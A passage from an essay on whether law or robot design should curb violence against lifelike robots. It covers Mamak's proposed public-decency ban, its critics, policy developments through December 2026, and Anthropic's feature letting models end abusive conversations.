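Mamak (2022), in *Should violence against robots be banned?*, proposes a narrower law that would forbid violence against lifelike robots in public but allow it in private, on grounds of public decency. Polish law, for example, punishes indecent acts and obscene language in public and restricts public drinking. People may be naked or drunk at home, but in the street they would make others uncomfortable. Mamak argues that if the public sees violence against robots the same way, consistency requires the law to treat it the same way.

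The ban would cover any robot that looks like a human or an animal, however simple it is inside. Mamak prefers this test to Darling's focus on social robots because a passer-by can see what a robot looks like but often can't tell what it is for. The ban would apply only to intentional violence, with an exception for artistic performances, and would not cover chatbots. An offender would get a reprimand or a fine, but no criminal record.

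One objection is that the state could teach people that robots feel nothing instead of punishing those who hit them. Mamak answers that people who already know this still feel for the robot, and the experiments on robot abuse support that answer. Unlike a man outraged by his neighbours' marriage, someone who winces at seeing a humanoid clubbed in the street may not believe that anyone has done wrong, so learning more about robots may not prevent the distress.

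The public ban would miss much of what provoked the debate. Mamak cites the anger at videos of Boston Dynamics robots, but the proposal doesn't cover showing violence on a screen, so a company could kick a robot on its own premises and post the video. The widower could also go on beating the Anna robot in his kitchen. A court might decide that he was acting in public if the whole street could hear the robot begging through an open window, but he could then comply by closing the window, and his son would still hear it from the next room.

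Apart from public decency, there is a good reason not to extend a ban into people's homes. To enforce it there, the police would need evidence, and the best evidence would often come from the robot. A country could require household robots to report their owners, but that would put every owner under surveillance at home, including people who have never hit anything. That much intrusion is hard to justify for preventing an uncertain and probably small increase in violence. The law could protect the son more directly. Making a child listen while his father beats a likeness of his dead mother might already count as emotional abuse, and a court could intervene for that reason without deciding anything about robots.

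Mamak expects that a public ban might change how people see robots, since laws sometimes shape public morality as well as reflect it. People who oppose moral status for robots could treat this side effect as a reason to reject the ban, as Mamak acknowledges. French law on animals shows how such a ban can expand. The Grammont law of 1850 punished people who mistreated domestic animals in public, and a decree of 1959 removed the condition that the abuse be public. This was progress because it brought the law closer to protecting the animals that suffer. The same change to a ban on abusing replicas that feel nothing would take the law further from its purpose.

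### Too little evidence, or too many bans

Sweeney opposes any legal protection of this kind. She thinks the evidence that abusing robots harms society is too weak to justify limiting what people may do, and that such limits are themselves a kind of harm. She also thinks disgust is not enough to justify a ban, since many people dislike visible tattoos but a liberal society doesn't ban them. People can also discourage bad behaviour without using the law. Sweeney remarks that it would be legal to teach her child to sacrifice all its teddies in a series of ceremonies, though it would not be good parenting.

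She also argues that anyone who would ban robot abuse because it is disturbing to watch should ban boxing too. This argument works against a ban that covers willing spectators, but less well against Mamak's, because people who see a robot abused at a bus stop haven't chosen to watch, unlike spectators at a boxing match.

Sweeney's last objection is that rights for robots would hold back useful machines, such as PARO, a robotic seal that keeps people with dementia company where a live pet would be risky. Whether this is a real problem depends on what the law forbids. A fine for clubbing a robot in the street would hardly affect PARO's makers. A right not to be switched off, altered or handled roughly would cause far more difficulty, since a confused patient might throw the seal and a hospital has to be able to wipe the seal's memory between patients. The objection is therefore a good reason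 to write any law narrowly rather than to have none.

Flattery also faces the objection that the same reasoning would let the state ban a third beer or police work. He replies that the argument concerns only robots that closely resemble people or animals, and that every attempt to turn morality into law faces the same difficulty. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a legislator who bans beating replicas may still allow the third beer.

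A better way to decide what to ban is to compare what people would lose under each ban. Societies need police officers, and moderate drinkers enjoy alcohol, so legislators restrict the dangerous part, for instance by banning drunk driving. Hardly anyone would lose much by giving up beating replicas. But this comparison also favors addressing the best-established risk first, and the evidence that alcohol contributes to violence is far better than the evidence about robots. A government that could pass only one bill to reduce assaults should probably target late-night drinking.

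### What governments had done by December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have made cruelty to robots an offence in its own right by the end of 2026. *The challenges of human robot interaction for substantive criminal law* treats it as an open question whether a robot could be the victim of a crime.

A few governments have given machines an official status, but there is little sign that it protects them. In 2017 Saudi Arabia made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, and a chatbot received official residency in Tokyo. Some American states have instead passed laws that deny personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that in September 2026 a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, was introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability.

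Laws like these rule out the guardian and the bank account, but they don't obviously rule out Darling's proposal. Dogs aren't legal persons either, and the law still forbids tormenting them.

Most of the new rules protect people from machines. In August 2026, San Mateo County, California, approved a resolution requiring permits and emergency kill switches for commercial humanoid robots, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). In October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in chatbots that talk to children, effective 1 January 2027. The penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Marc Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law could therefore require a company to delete a replica that a child loves, even though its purpose is to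 protect children.

China went furthest in regulating attachment itself. In early December 2026, its industry ministry published draft rules for humanoid robots that would limit "excessive emotional companionship" (The Straits Times, *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots*, 2026). Each robot would have to remind users regularly that it is not human and have a one-click control that turns off its emotional modes. A robot would need a person's consent before starting physical contact (Slashdot, *China Seeks To Regulate Relationships Between Humans and Robots*, 2026). The draft also calls for tamper-proof identification (Stan, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, 2026).

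The ministry recognises that companionship can help people, especially the elderly, and wants essential companionship functions to stay available without extra payment. This would help prevent a manufacturer from exploiting the son's attachment by charging him more to keep them. The one-click control is harder to use fairly in a shared house. If the widower presses it because he can't bear to hear Anna's voice ask about his day, his son loses her voice too.

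### Making fewer machines that seem to suffer

Design rules govern how companies build and run robots, and Flattery thinks anyone who accepts his argument should start with them. If lifelike robots are dangerous because mistreating them may make people callous, a law protecting those robots protects the source of the danger. A simpler remedy is to build fewer of them. He proposes that, other things being equal, designers should minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will deal with. This would reduce the risk more effectively than giving robots rights, and it would avoid a divisive change in the law.

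The principle doesn't require designers to prevent every attachment, which would be hopeless because people can become attached even to rocks, as some did when they kept them as pets in the 1970s. Flattery concerns reactions that people can't help having, such as flinching when a robot cries out, whereas treating a rock as a friend is a choice. The principle can also give way to stronger moral reasons, for example if a robot needs an expressive face to provide important health care.

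A group of British roboticists and other experts, including Margaret Boden, had earlier proposed that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and that their "machine nature should be transparent". Flattery notes that a robot could satisfy this rule with a see-through panel that shows its circuits. The roboticists were worried about companies exploiting people who are mistaken about a machine, and the panel would correct that mistake. But it might not stop people from flinching, and Flattery is worried about people who know exactly what the machine is.

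In 2025 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed a third rule, the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which designers should make machines that draw emotional reactions appropriate to the machines' capacities and moral status. The design should not move people to rescue a machine that feels nothing or leave them indifferent to one that can suffer.

For machines that feel nothing, this rule and Flattery's lead to much the same design choices. They differ if a company builds a machine that can feel pain and houses it in a plain grey box. Its owners will never hear it cry, so they can't become callous by learning to ignore its cries, and Flattery's concern about callousness gives no reason to change the design. The roboticists wouldn't object either if the box was truthfully labelled as containing a machine. Only Schwitzgebel and Sebo's rule would require the company to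 give the box some way of showing its pain. Their rule is therefore safer where nobody is sure what a machine feels, but harder to follow, because designers have to estimate the machine's moral status before they can decide how it should appear.

### When the likeness is the point

Flattery's principle seems to count against making the Anna robot at all. Making it look less like a person would defeat its purpose of comforting the widower. A see-through panel in its back would satisfy the roboticists, and he already knows it is a machine. But the company still needs a moral reason for making the robot that outweighs the risk to other people. Its profits are not such a reason. Comforting a grieving family may be, though a recording of Anna's voice could perhaps provide some of that comfort without creating a humanlike body that someone could beat.

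Even if the family's grief justifies the likeness, it doesn't justify everything the robot does. The widower wanted a companion that hums while it cooks, but he probably didn't want one that begs when he hits it. The manufacturer could keep Anna's face, voice and habits but leave out the display of pain, so that when hit, the robot would stop moving and stay silent until someone restarted it. This would spare the son from hearing his mother's voice plead, though he would still hear the poker.

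Schwitzgebel and Sebo's rule helps explain why this is the right place to draw the line. When the humming moves the son, he is responding to Anna, whom he has every reason to love, much as he might respond to a photograph of her. A robot that begs for mercy draws his concern to itself, though it can't benefit from that concern. The division isn't perfect, because a robot that asks about his day also seems to take an interest in him, but a designer can still see that screams do more harm than humming.

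If the screams are removed, a visitor might find it more disturbing to see Anna's face go blank under a blow than to hear it cry out. A child who sees the robot show no distress when hit might also conclude that hitting is harmless, though Levy's worry about bad examples would apply to a screaming robot too. A design rule can remove some occasions for cruelty but can't change a person's cruel disposition.

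### Ending a conversation for the model's sake

A company could also let a machine end an interaction. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its language models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service. The company meant this for rare cases in which a user kept making harmful or abusive requests after the model had repeatedly tried to redirect the conversation. It told the models not to end a conversation when someone might be in imminent danger of harming themselves or others.

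Anthropic said it had developed the feature mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. It was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, but considered the feature an easy precaution in case they did. It also said the feature had some relevance to alignment and safeguards. Its main reason was therefore a direct concern for the model's own interests, if it has any.

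Someone who cared only about carry-over could have introduced a similar feature, but would probably have designed it differently. In Anthropic's version, a user whose conversation has ended can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This may still give the model a useful way out of a particular exchange, but it does little to stop the user from practising cruelty. A week's suspension would do that better. A designer worried about carry-over would also have no reason to let the model choose when to end a conversation, and could instead cut off anyone who typed abuse for more than ten minutes.

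Evidence that the models feel nothing would remove Anthropic's main reason for the feature, but it would not weaken the case for suspending cruel users. The Anna robot example already assumes that the robot feels nothing. If its manufacturer programmed it to leave the room when the widower picked up the poker, that could be a sensible precaution for his son's sake, but leaving would not benefit the robot.
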